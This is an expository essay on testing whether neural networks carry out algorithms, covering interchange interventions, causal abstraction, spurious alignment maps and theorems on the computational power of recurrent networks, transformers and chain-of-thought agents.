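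The parity network shows how independent these descriptions are. Its update rule had the same form whether it worked as a lookup table or followed the general algorithm. Only the weights had changed, so we could not have detected the difference by studying the chip or the program.

To identify a learned procedure, researchers have to pair patterns of activation with the states of a proposed algorithm, which brings back Putnam's problem. Under mild assumptions, an unrestricted pairing can provably match any network to any algorithm. But networks are much easier to investigate than rocks, because researchers can set the activations to values they choose and run the network again. This lets them test Chalmers's claims about what would have happened. They can also answer Copeland's objection by fixing the pairing on some inputs and then testing it on others.

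## Testing by intervention whether a network carries out an algorithm

If a network follows a particular algorithm, its activations should contain the intermediate values the algorithm computes. Researchers often check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations. For a network that computes parity, they might record the hidden state after each bit and train a probe to predict whether the number of ones so far is odd. If the probe is accurate on new strings, the hidden state carries this information.

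However, the network may not use the information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a probe could still read the gender from it perfectly. A powerful probe can also compute the property itself. For example, a large enough classifier could learn to determine the parity of 20 raw bits, even though nothing had computed the parity beforehand.

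Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for a representation, the first two of which they share with Yetman. It must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the network's activations and observe the output.

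### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on both, replace some activations in the base run with the corresponding ones from the source run, and let the base run continue. They then make the matching replacement in the proposed algorithm. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should agree with the algorithm's.

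Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", matches. A pair of stars matches a pair of circles, because the objects within each pair are the same. A star and a circle match a square and a triangle, because the objects within each pair are different. Chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

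An obvious algorithm makes three comparisons. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are the same and to 0 if they differ, then sets B₂ in the same way for the other two objects. Finally, it sets the answer, C, to 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂ and to 0 ("no") otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network with hand-chosen weights. If each input x₁ to x₄ is 0 or 1, the first layer computes

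- u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

When x₁ and x₂ are the same, u₁ and u₂ are both 0. When they differ, one of the two units is 1. The units u₃ and u₄ treat the other pair in the same way. The next layer computes

- v₁ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄) and v₂ = max(0, u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂)
- v₃ = u₁ + u₂ and v₄ = u₃ + u₄

The output is y = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄), where 0 means "yes" and anything larger means "no".

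The proposed match assigns u₁ and u₂ to B₁, and u₃ and u₄ to B₂. To test the match for B₂, we take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source input, and copy u₃ and u₄ from the source run into the base run.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, u₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| u₃, u₄ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
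| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

The algorithm predicts this result. In the base run B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so the answer is "no". The swap changes B₂ to 0, which makes the two values equal and the answer "yes". Both original runs answered "no", so the swap didn't simply carry over the source's answer. (The minus signs in the formula for y are essential. With +0.99, y would be 1.98 after the swap, which means "no".)

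### The general condition

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it leaves out some of the network's detail but still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level system, here the network.
- H is the high-level model, here the algorithm.
- i is an intervention on the network, and Lᵢ is the network with that intervention in place.
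- Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm with the corresponding intervention in place.

To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values for every intervention that ω covers.

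In the example, i sets the inputs to 1, 0, 1, 1 and the units u₃ and u₄ to 1 and 0. After the run, τ computes B₁ from whether u₁ equals u₂, B₂ from whether u₃ equals u₄, and C from whether y is 0. This gives B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. It leaves out the v units because nothing in the algorithm corresponds to them. The matching intervention on the algorithm, ω(i), sets the inputs to 1, 0, 1, 1 and B₂ to 0. Running the algorithm then gives B₁ = 0 and C = 1, the same values that τ gave for the network.

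This network is small enough to check completely. Its output y depends only on the sums u₁ + u₂ and u₃ + u₄, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they differ, so the condition holds for every swap.

### Variables spread over many units

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Usually several units together store several values, which was a problem for Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and the network uses a + b for one variable and a − b for another. Swapping only the first unit's activation would change both variables. But if we describe the same activations with new axes, one along a + b and the other along a − b, we can change either variable without changing the other.

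An alignment map translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, which trains such a map. The map converts activations into new coordinates, and the researchers choose how many coordinates each variable gets. They freeze the network's weights. For many pairs of inputs, they convert the activations, swap the coordinates that belong to a variable, convert the result back and let the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out pairs of inputs for which the answers match.

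The standard form of the search allows only rotations of the axes. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the same-relation task, they found no match between the algorithm's variables and sets of individual units, but found the three comparisons after a rotation. Some psychologists had argued that a neural network could not learn to generalize on such tasks.

A network may not store its variables in a way that a rotation can reveal. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. No rotation separates the two. More flexible maps might, but a flexible map, like a powerful probe, might itself compute the variables it is meant to find in the network.

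### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, the test is empty. Under five assumptions, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
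3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer to every input.

The proof works because every layer still contains the whole input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activations and calculate what each of the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, it can calculate the answer the algorithm would give and set the activations to values that produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network and its states. Geiger and colleagues note that the result is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, since these matches hold under intervention,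 as Chalmers demanded.

The assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second one, if we ignore rounding. But that assumption can fail in other networks. For example, after van Rossem and Saxe's parity network merged its states, different strings produced the same hidden state. No map can recover the exact string from a merged state, so the finished network can't match an algorithm that keeps the whole string in memory.

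The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They compared leaving the units unchanged, rotating them, and passing them through a reversible neural network, which is a flexible nonlinear map. On the same-relation task, rotations worked worse in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier layers, but the difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The rotation results alone might suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. The nonlinear maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks whose weights were still random.

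Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the open Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

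This seems to conflict with the fifth assumption, because a randomly initialised model can't do the task. The likely explanation is that the theorem and the score cover different runs. The theorem requires agreement under every intervention and also when there is none, so the network must give correct answers without intervention. The score counts answers after a swap, in which the map writes new activations into the middle of the network. The remaining layers then only have to turn different activations into different names, and the map can be trained to find which activations produce which name. A network can therefore get a perfect score but fail the task without intervention, in which case it does not meet the full condition for causal abstraction.

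Trained maps also fall short of what the theorem guarantees. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the same-relation task that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Even the nonlinear maps scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, apparently because they were too small. On the language task, accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the map's training data.

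If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. In the largest Pythia model, rotations had the advantage that their accuracy rose as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. The rotations' accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, so they too may have learned part of the task.

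### What an explanation should predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They think any match that satisfies the condition shows how one could control the network in terms of the algorithm, and they consider this a legitimate minimal notion of implementation. But they don't think every true claim of implementation is explanatory.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair is the same but then works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part of it records whether the second pair is the same, but we can recover that value by checking whether the circuit's two results agree. If they do, the second pair is the same. For example, if the first pair is different and the final answer is "no", the second pair must be the same. Under this translation the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm.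 But to change B₁ alone, we would have to replace the rule for the final answer with one that ignores the first pair. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

They think a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Prediction matters because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how it will respond to further training, and study tasks, such as "judge whether these are the same", that have no fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child passes the same-relation test with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the three-comparison algorithm, she should pass with arrows too. If she fails, the state that stood for "same" covered at most a limited range of objects.

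Some evidence suggests this standard is workable. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers used only linear maps to locate a model's variables for tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. The variables helped them predict how the model would behave when the task changed, for example from prices in Canadian dollars to prices in Turkish lira.

The reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting that, on the minimal notion, a network that has memorized its inputs may also implement the general algorithm. We can then use only predictions to settle whether memorization or the algorithm explains its success, and a prediction can always fail later. Even the hand-built network fails on some inputs. It matches the algorithm perfectly when its inputs are 0 or 1, and it also handles most other numbers. But given (200, 0, 1, 0) it produces 0.01, which means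 "no", although the numbers within each pair differ and the answer should be "yes". It goes wrong whenever the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other, unless the smaller difference is zero.

### Spurious matches with linear maps

Limiting the search to linear maps would avoid the theorem, but *Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can still join two unrelated properties of a network and make them look like one variable.

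The simplest case is a rule, absent from English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. But its activations may vary with the subject's gender along one direction, while shifting them along another direction changes the verb from singular to plural. A swap that detects gender along the first direction and shifts the activations along the second will then make the model behave as if it followed the rule.

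With a linear map, swapping a single coordinate has the effect

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where each h is a vector of activations, r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The dot product measures how far the source differs from the base along r.

This can go wrong in a model with just two coordinates, one for gender and one for verb number, that chooses a plural verb when the number coordinate is above zero. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take singular verbs. Let r be (1, 0), which reads only gender, and let w be (1, 1). Swapping from the woman into the man adds 2w, or (2, 2), to (−1, −1). The result is (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (−1, −3), so the verb stays singular. A swap between two masculine subjects changes nothing. The made-up rule predicts all of these results.

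A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction. In this example, a rotation that weights the two coordinates equally would move the man only to (0, 0), the boundary between singular and plural. But if the gender coordinates were −2 and 2, the same rotation would give (0, 1) and succeed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce such matches, which they call parasite features, though the conditions are stricter for rotations. For linear maps in general, one direction must separate the inputs cleanly, another must control the output, and the gap between the groups must be large enough relative to the variation within each group.

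Real models meet these conditions well enough. In Pythia-1B, rotating the activations and then stretching a single plane made gender control the verb more strongly than rotation alone did. In GPT-2 Medium, rotation alone worked about as well as the more flexible map. In Llama 3.1 8B, another map made the model's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. The swap made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative, even for nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data.

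Nobody would propose these rules, so finding them does little harm in itself. Two-digit addition is a more worrying case because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. If it adds as people do on paper, some variable should record whether to carry a one. This variable would be 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11, so copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches with plain rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search with the slightly more flexible map found one.

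Sutter, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the model used the plane that the map had found. They moved activations around within the plane and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one lay at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In the same test on real agreement between subject and verb, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the answer. They also removed the plane from the activations, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the plane, though not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

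The most telling check was to train the same kind of map on false rules, in which the carry changed the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The maps succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of cases for every number. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so the success with 10 is no evidence that the model carries. The model may still carry in some way that the map couldn't capture.

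### What a convincing test has to include

High accuracy after a swap is necessary, but researchers also need to know what the same search would find where the algorithm is absent. They can run the search on a network with random weights, on a model that fails the task, and with rules that are plainly false. Only accuracy clearly above that of these controls is evidence for the algorithm. It also helps to choose the type of map in advance, because making the map more and more flexible will eventually produce a match.

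The test inputs should differ in kind from those used to train the map. Testing on new names revealed the problem with the nonlinear maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, but testing on new words did not reveal the parasite in the review task. Researchers therefore also have to compare the algorithm's output with the model's output without any intervention. This comparison rules out the made-up verb rule, because the model writes "the woman is", contrary to the rule. It can't show whether a model uses a carry when adding, because a model that adds correctly in some other way gives the same answers.

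In such cases, disabling the supposed variable is more informative, provided the algorithm implies which errors should follow. If a model stores the carry in one place, fixing the value there at 0 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, but not its answer to 18 + 11, which involves no carry. A general fall in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because damage to almost any important part of a network could cause one.

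Finally, the test has to include cases where rival algorithms give different results. Suppose a recurrent network has learned parity from strings of up to 10 bits, either as a lookup table with a separate state for every string or as a two-state machine. If we copy its hidden state after 111 into a run that has read 11 and has two bits left, both versions will finish with the flipped answer. This swap shows that the hidden state matters, but not which version the network uses. To tell them apart, we can copy in the state that follows a nine-bit string, with five bits still to come. The table has no states for strings longer than 10 bits, so it can handle only one more bit, while the two-state machine still gives the right answer.

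## What theorems show about networks with and without a running state

Interventions test what one trained network does, whereas theorems can cover every network of a given design, whatever its weights. Some theorems show that suitable weights exist for a task, usually by constructing them. Others show that no weights would work, so training can't find any that do.

### A stack in one number

Theorists usually compare a network's computing power with that of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of machine state and symbol, the table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, and so can run any algorithm given enough time and memory.

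Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights are Turing-complete. A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but the network has a fixed number of units, so they let the number of digits in an activation grow. They first split the tape at the head into two stacks, which are lists that a machine can change only at the top. To move the head one cell to the right, the machine takes the top symbol off the right-hand stack and puts it on the left-hand one.

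Each stack then becomes a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. A 0 in the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is simply 0. The stack 1, 0, with the 1 on top, is

q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16

The units apply a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. This is enough for every stack operation:

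- To read the top symbol, compute σ(4q − 2). Here 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 5/4, which σ turns into 1, so the top symbol is 1.
- To remove a top symbol I, compute 4q − 2I − 1. Here 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, which is the code for a stack that holds a single 0.
- To add a symbol I, compute q/4 + (2I + 1)/4. Putting the 1 back gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16.
- To test whether the stack is empty, compute σ(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

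Because of the unused digits, a stack with a 0 on top always has a code below 1/2, and a stack with a 1 on top always has a code of at least 3/4, however many symbols lie underneath. In ordinary binary, a 0 followed by many 1s would have almost the same code as a single 1, and no simple unit could reliably separate the two codes.

The remaining units hold the machine's state and select the next operation. Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program supplied as input. *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Kilian and Siegelmann, 1996) extends the result to noise-free networks with a smooth activation function.

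### What rounding leaves

This proof needs an activation with as many digits as the stack has symbols. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, wrote a runnable version and measured how soon a computer's numbers run out of precision. One variant uses base 40, so removing a symbol multiplies the rounding error by 40. A standard 64-bit number then allows nine reliable removals, enough to check the brackets in a string of eight symbols. The proof also lets the network take any number of steps after the input ends, whereas recurrent networks in practice take one step per symbol, as *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out.

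If N units store p bits each, the network has at most 2ᴺᵖ states, so it is a finite automaton. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that a common type of recurrent network, with fixed precision, can do exactly what finite automata can do. Such networks can compute parity, which needs only two states, but they cannot match brackets in every string, because a string can open more brackets than the network has states to count them with.

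A laptop also has finitely many states, yet we still say it runs algorithms. At 32 bits per unit, the 100-unit parity network of van Rossem and Saxe has up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. This limit is so large that we can infer little from it about what such a network does on inputs of ordinary length.

Siegelmann and Sontag also considered networks whose weights can be any real number, with infinitely many digits. These networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the digits of a single weight can serve as an infinitely long lookup table that lists the answer for every possible input.

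### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer has no stack to update during a single forward pass, so computer scientists compare it with a circuit, an arrangement of logic gates through which signals travel once, from input to output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as inputs get longer and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT gates can take any number of inputs.

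Parity belongs to TC⁰. A majority gate with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether a string has at least k ones. For 20 bits, 20 such gates work in parallel, one for each k. A few more layers of gates then check whether the number of ones is odd, by testing whether it is at least one but less than two, at least three but less than four, and so on. A longer string needs more gates but no more depth.

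*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that every transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Each layer only adds, multiplies and averages, which a circuit of fixed depth can do, and joining a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. This precision is reasonable, since 20 bits can number a million positions.

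If numerical precision is fixed for all input lengths, transformers can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class that has no majority gates and does not include parity. The two-layer parity transformer with hand-chosen weights must therefore use more precise numbers as its input strings get longer.

TC⁰ still contains many problems, including multiplication and sorting, but it seems to exclude those that need long chains of steps in which each step depends on the result of the last. State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation through a sequence of changes, and it often involves such chains. Suppose five different cups stand in a row and each instruction rearranges them. There are 120 possible orders, so a recurrent network can track the cups with 120 states and one update per instruction. A transformer has to work out the final order in a fixed number of layers, however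 long the list of instructions.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can track five cups over lists of every length in one pass.

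Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem can't be split into a fixed number of counting stages. With three or four cups it can, even though the order of the instructions matters. Finding the parity of a string takes only counting, because the order of the bits doesn't matter.

A network could solve the problem if its depth grew slowly with the number of instructions. A circuit can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then do the same with the results, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. If each layer could do one round, 30 layers would cover about a billion instructions. The theorem alone is therefore a poor explanation for why a deep language model loses track of a few dozen changes.

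### Recurrent models with the same limit

Recurrence seems to offer a way out, and many developers have returned to it with state-space models, which process long texts more cheaply than attention does. Their state follows a linear rule:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices, and xₜ is the input at step t. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that several popular designs are nevertheless confined to TC⁰. Writing out three steps from an empty state shows why:

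h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

The final state is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the S4 model, A is the same matrix at every step, so the weights are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A changes with the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each coordinate by a separate number. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of weights for all positions at once, which is also why these models train quickly on parallel hardware.

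Rearranging five cups corresponds to multiplying 5 × 5 matrices whose product depends on their order. A layer of Mamba uses diagonal matrices, whose product doesn't depend on order, so it can't represent the rearrangements directly. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained networks on sequences drawn from 60 of the 120 rearrangements, a subset that is just as hard. A conventional recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried, while Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. A modified S4 whose full matrix could change with the input also worked with a fixed number of layers.

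An update rule that runs from left to right guarantees step-by-step computation only if no shallow circuit can compute the same result in parallel.

### Shortcuts

For many tasks such a collapse is no handicap. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T, by the same pairing method as for the cups. For many automata a fixed number of layers is enough.

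For example, the two-state parity machine reduces to counting. A light switch with the instructions "on", "off" and "leave" reduces to a search, since only the most recent "on" or "off" matters, and one attention step can find it. An old theorem in automata theory shows how to build any finite automaton from components that either reset like the switch or permute their states. If counters can handle the permuting components, the depth need not grow with T. For rearranging objects such as cups, counters stop being enough when there are five objects.

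This kind of shortcut is still an algorithm, but it doesn't step through the automaton's states one after another. A researcher who looked for an "odd or even" variable that flips at each 1 might not find one, but would be wrong to conclude that the network had memorized its answers.

### Writing the state down

A chain of thought removes the limit of a single pass. To track the cups, a transformer can write down their current order after each instruction, so each forward pass only has to apply one instruction to the last order it wrote.

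How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these results for inputs of length n:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that takes time proportional to n, and none that needs more than about n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
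| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The results in the rows for about n steps and for polynomially many steps assume a simplified form of attention that averages only over the positions with the highest score.

Counting the possible chains of thought explains the second row. If each step writes one of two tokens, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, keep the one that the transformer would have written and read off its answer. The number of chains stays polynomial as long as the number of steps grows only in proportion to log n.

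To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes a token at each step that records what the machine did. It never writes out the tape itself, so when it needs the symbol under the head, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

Repeating layers is another way to add depth. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that about log n repetitions are enough for every finite automaton, including the one for five cups. Log n loops thus achieve what log n written steps apparently can't. A written step passes on one token from a fixed vocabulary, while a loop passes on all the activations at every position, so a circuit can't try out all the possibilities.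 (Whether trained models benefit from such hidden steps is an experimental question.)

### One machine or a family of machines

Several papers conclude from such proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to suggest that nothing fundamental prevents transformers from managing state correctly, though they struggle with it in practice. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs concern a family of transformers. The proofs assume a longer context window (the text a model can read at once), more precise numbers, or both as the input or chain of thought grows. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision.

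Kolaitis and Sengupta don't count the length of the context window as part of the transformer, which in their view can read inputs of any length, just as a finite automaton can. This seems defensible if the weights and numerical precision stay the same as inputs get longer, since a Turing machine doesn't become a different machine when it uses more tape. It is harder to defend if longer inputs also require greater precision.

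Cui and colleagues then examine what one fixed model can compute when a simple mechanism decides which tokens enter its window. If the system replaces old text with a summary whenever the window is full, it needs only constant memory, so it can do no more than a finite automaton and can't, for example, check sums of arbitrarily long numbers. If it instead reads from the front of a queue, appends each new token to the back and deletes the front token, it is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. If it can read and write an external memory, it can be Turing-complete.

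The queue needs a window of only two tokens. A transformer with a two-token window and a fixed vocabulary is a function from pairs of tokens to tokens, so we could write it out as a finite table. A Turing machine's rules are also a finite table. Whether we find lookup or an algorithm therefore depends on which part of a system we examine. A system that repeatedly consults a small table and has a memory to write on can carry out an algorithm, even though each step is only a lookup. Block's conversation machine also looks things up repeatedly, but its table has a ready-made entry for every conversation history.

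Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, remove the limit on the window and still find that one transformer falls short. With finite precision, the numbers that encode positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. With infinite precision a different problem remains. Attention scores in a fixed transformer can't exceed some ceiling, so among enough tokens no single one can keep a large share of the attention. For a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last changes the output scores by at most

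C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends on the transformer. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. In parity or arithmetic a single symbol can change the answer, so if we require the preferred token to win by some fixed margin, the transformer must fail on long enough inputs, even with a chain of thought. Whether infinite-precision transformers are Turing-complete without such a requirement remains open.

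Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent is Turing-complete if it consists of finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools for reading and writing. They also compared three language models with and without such a memory on arithmetic expressions. The tools only copied text, while the models chose each operation and carried it out. With 30 operators, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the same models answering in one response. This supports the use of external memory, but it hardly tests the theorems. Expressions with 30 operators are far shorter than the lengths at which position codes repeat, and many of the errors that the memory prevented were probably ordinary slips.

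### Algorithms at a reasonable cost

To read a distant cell on its tape, a Turing machine has to move its head past every cell in between, so an algorithm that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² steps on a Turing machine. A chain of thought that simulates a Turing machine has the same slowdown.

In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid it by simulating the Word RAM, an idealized ordinary computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. Whenever the program changes a cell, the transformer writes the cell's address and new value into its chain of thought. To read a cell, it uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address. If w is the number of bits in a memory cell, each instruction takes about w² tokens, or about w if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Ignoring constant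 factors, a program of a million steps with 20-bit cells therefore takes 400 million tokens, or 20 million without multiplication and division, instead of a trillion. No method that writes everything out can do much better, because writing a 20-bit value takes about 20 tokens from a small alphabet.

In this version the transformer must become slightly wider as inputs grow. Li and colleagues show that a fixed width is enough if the chain of thought can consist of vectors instead of tokens, or if the model also has one linear recurrent layer. Some transformer can therefore run textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting or finding the shortest path through a graph, in close to their usual number of steps.

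### Whether the cache is a state

In the chain-of-thought constructions, the transformer carries information forward only in the text, so it may not have an internal state at all. Oren and colleagues count the key-value cache as an internal state, but the model can rebuild the cache from the text at any time. Cui and colleagues accordingly define a transformer as a fixed function from the text in its window to probabilities for the next token, and under this definition the cache only saves time.

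A recurrent network's hidden state can also be recomputed. After 10,000 bits, it is a function of those bits, and we can recover it by running the network again from the start. So the fact that a transformer's cache can be recomputed doesn't show that it isn't a running state. The cache meets the definition of one. A transformer that keeps its cache can continue without the earlier text, just as a recurrent network can continue from its hidden state alone. And if we replaced some cached values with those from another text, later outputs could change even though the visible text stayed the same.

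A transformer's cache is still a weaker kind of state than a recurrent network's hidden state. After 10,000 bits, a hidden state has been updated 10,000 times, with each update applied to the result of the one before. In a transformer with 50 layers, information moves up a layer whenever attention passes it to a later position, so no cached value results from more than 50 layers of computation, however long the text. The TC⁰ bound expresses this difference. The cache gives a transformer an excellent memory of what it has read, but doesn't add another sequential step of computation for every token.

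People who deny that transformers have a state are often making this second point, and they are right about it. But the cached values are results of computation on the text, not just a copy of it, and they may represent things that the text never mentions.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A proof that some weights carry out an algorithm doesn't show how likely training is to find them. Bates's networks run Turing machines correctly without training, because his program computes the weights from each machine's table of rules. Bates leaves open how much disturbance these weights can tolerate and whether further training would replace the general method with shortcuts. Cui and colleagues likewise warn that Turing-completeness doesn't imply that a model can acquire a solution or use it reliably.

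Qiao and colleagues go further, showing that a trained transformer of infinite precision has zero probability of getting arithmetic right at every length. The result assumes that only a limited number of chains of thought count as acceptable for each input, and that training spreads its results continuously over the possible weights. Exact success at all lengths is an extreme demand, and a model that fails to meet it may still be right at every length that anyone will use.

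Transformers of practical size can compute parity with suitable weights, but training tends not to find those weights. Liu and colleagues found the same with their automata. Ordinary training produced shallow transformers that were almost perfect on familiar kinds of sequences, but their accuracy fell when the sequences became longer or the mix of symbols changed. A general shortcut existed in each case, but training had found a different solution that agreed with it on the training data.

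## Algorithms that small networks learn on artificial tasks

Training sometimes produces a general procedure, as in the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe. The best evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows every possible input, which inputs the network was trained on, and at least one correct procedure. For example, researchers can withhold some entries from a complete table of sums and be certain that the network was never trained on them, whereas it is hard to rule out that a pretrained language model's training text contained the answer to a test question.

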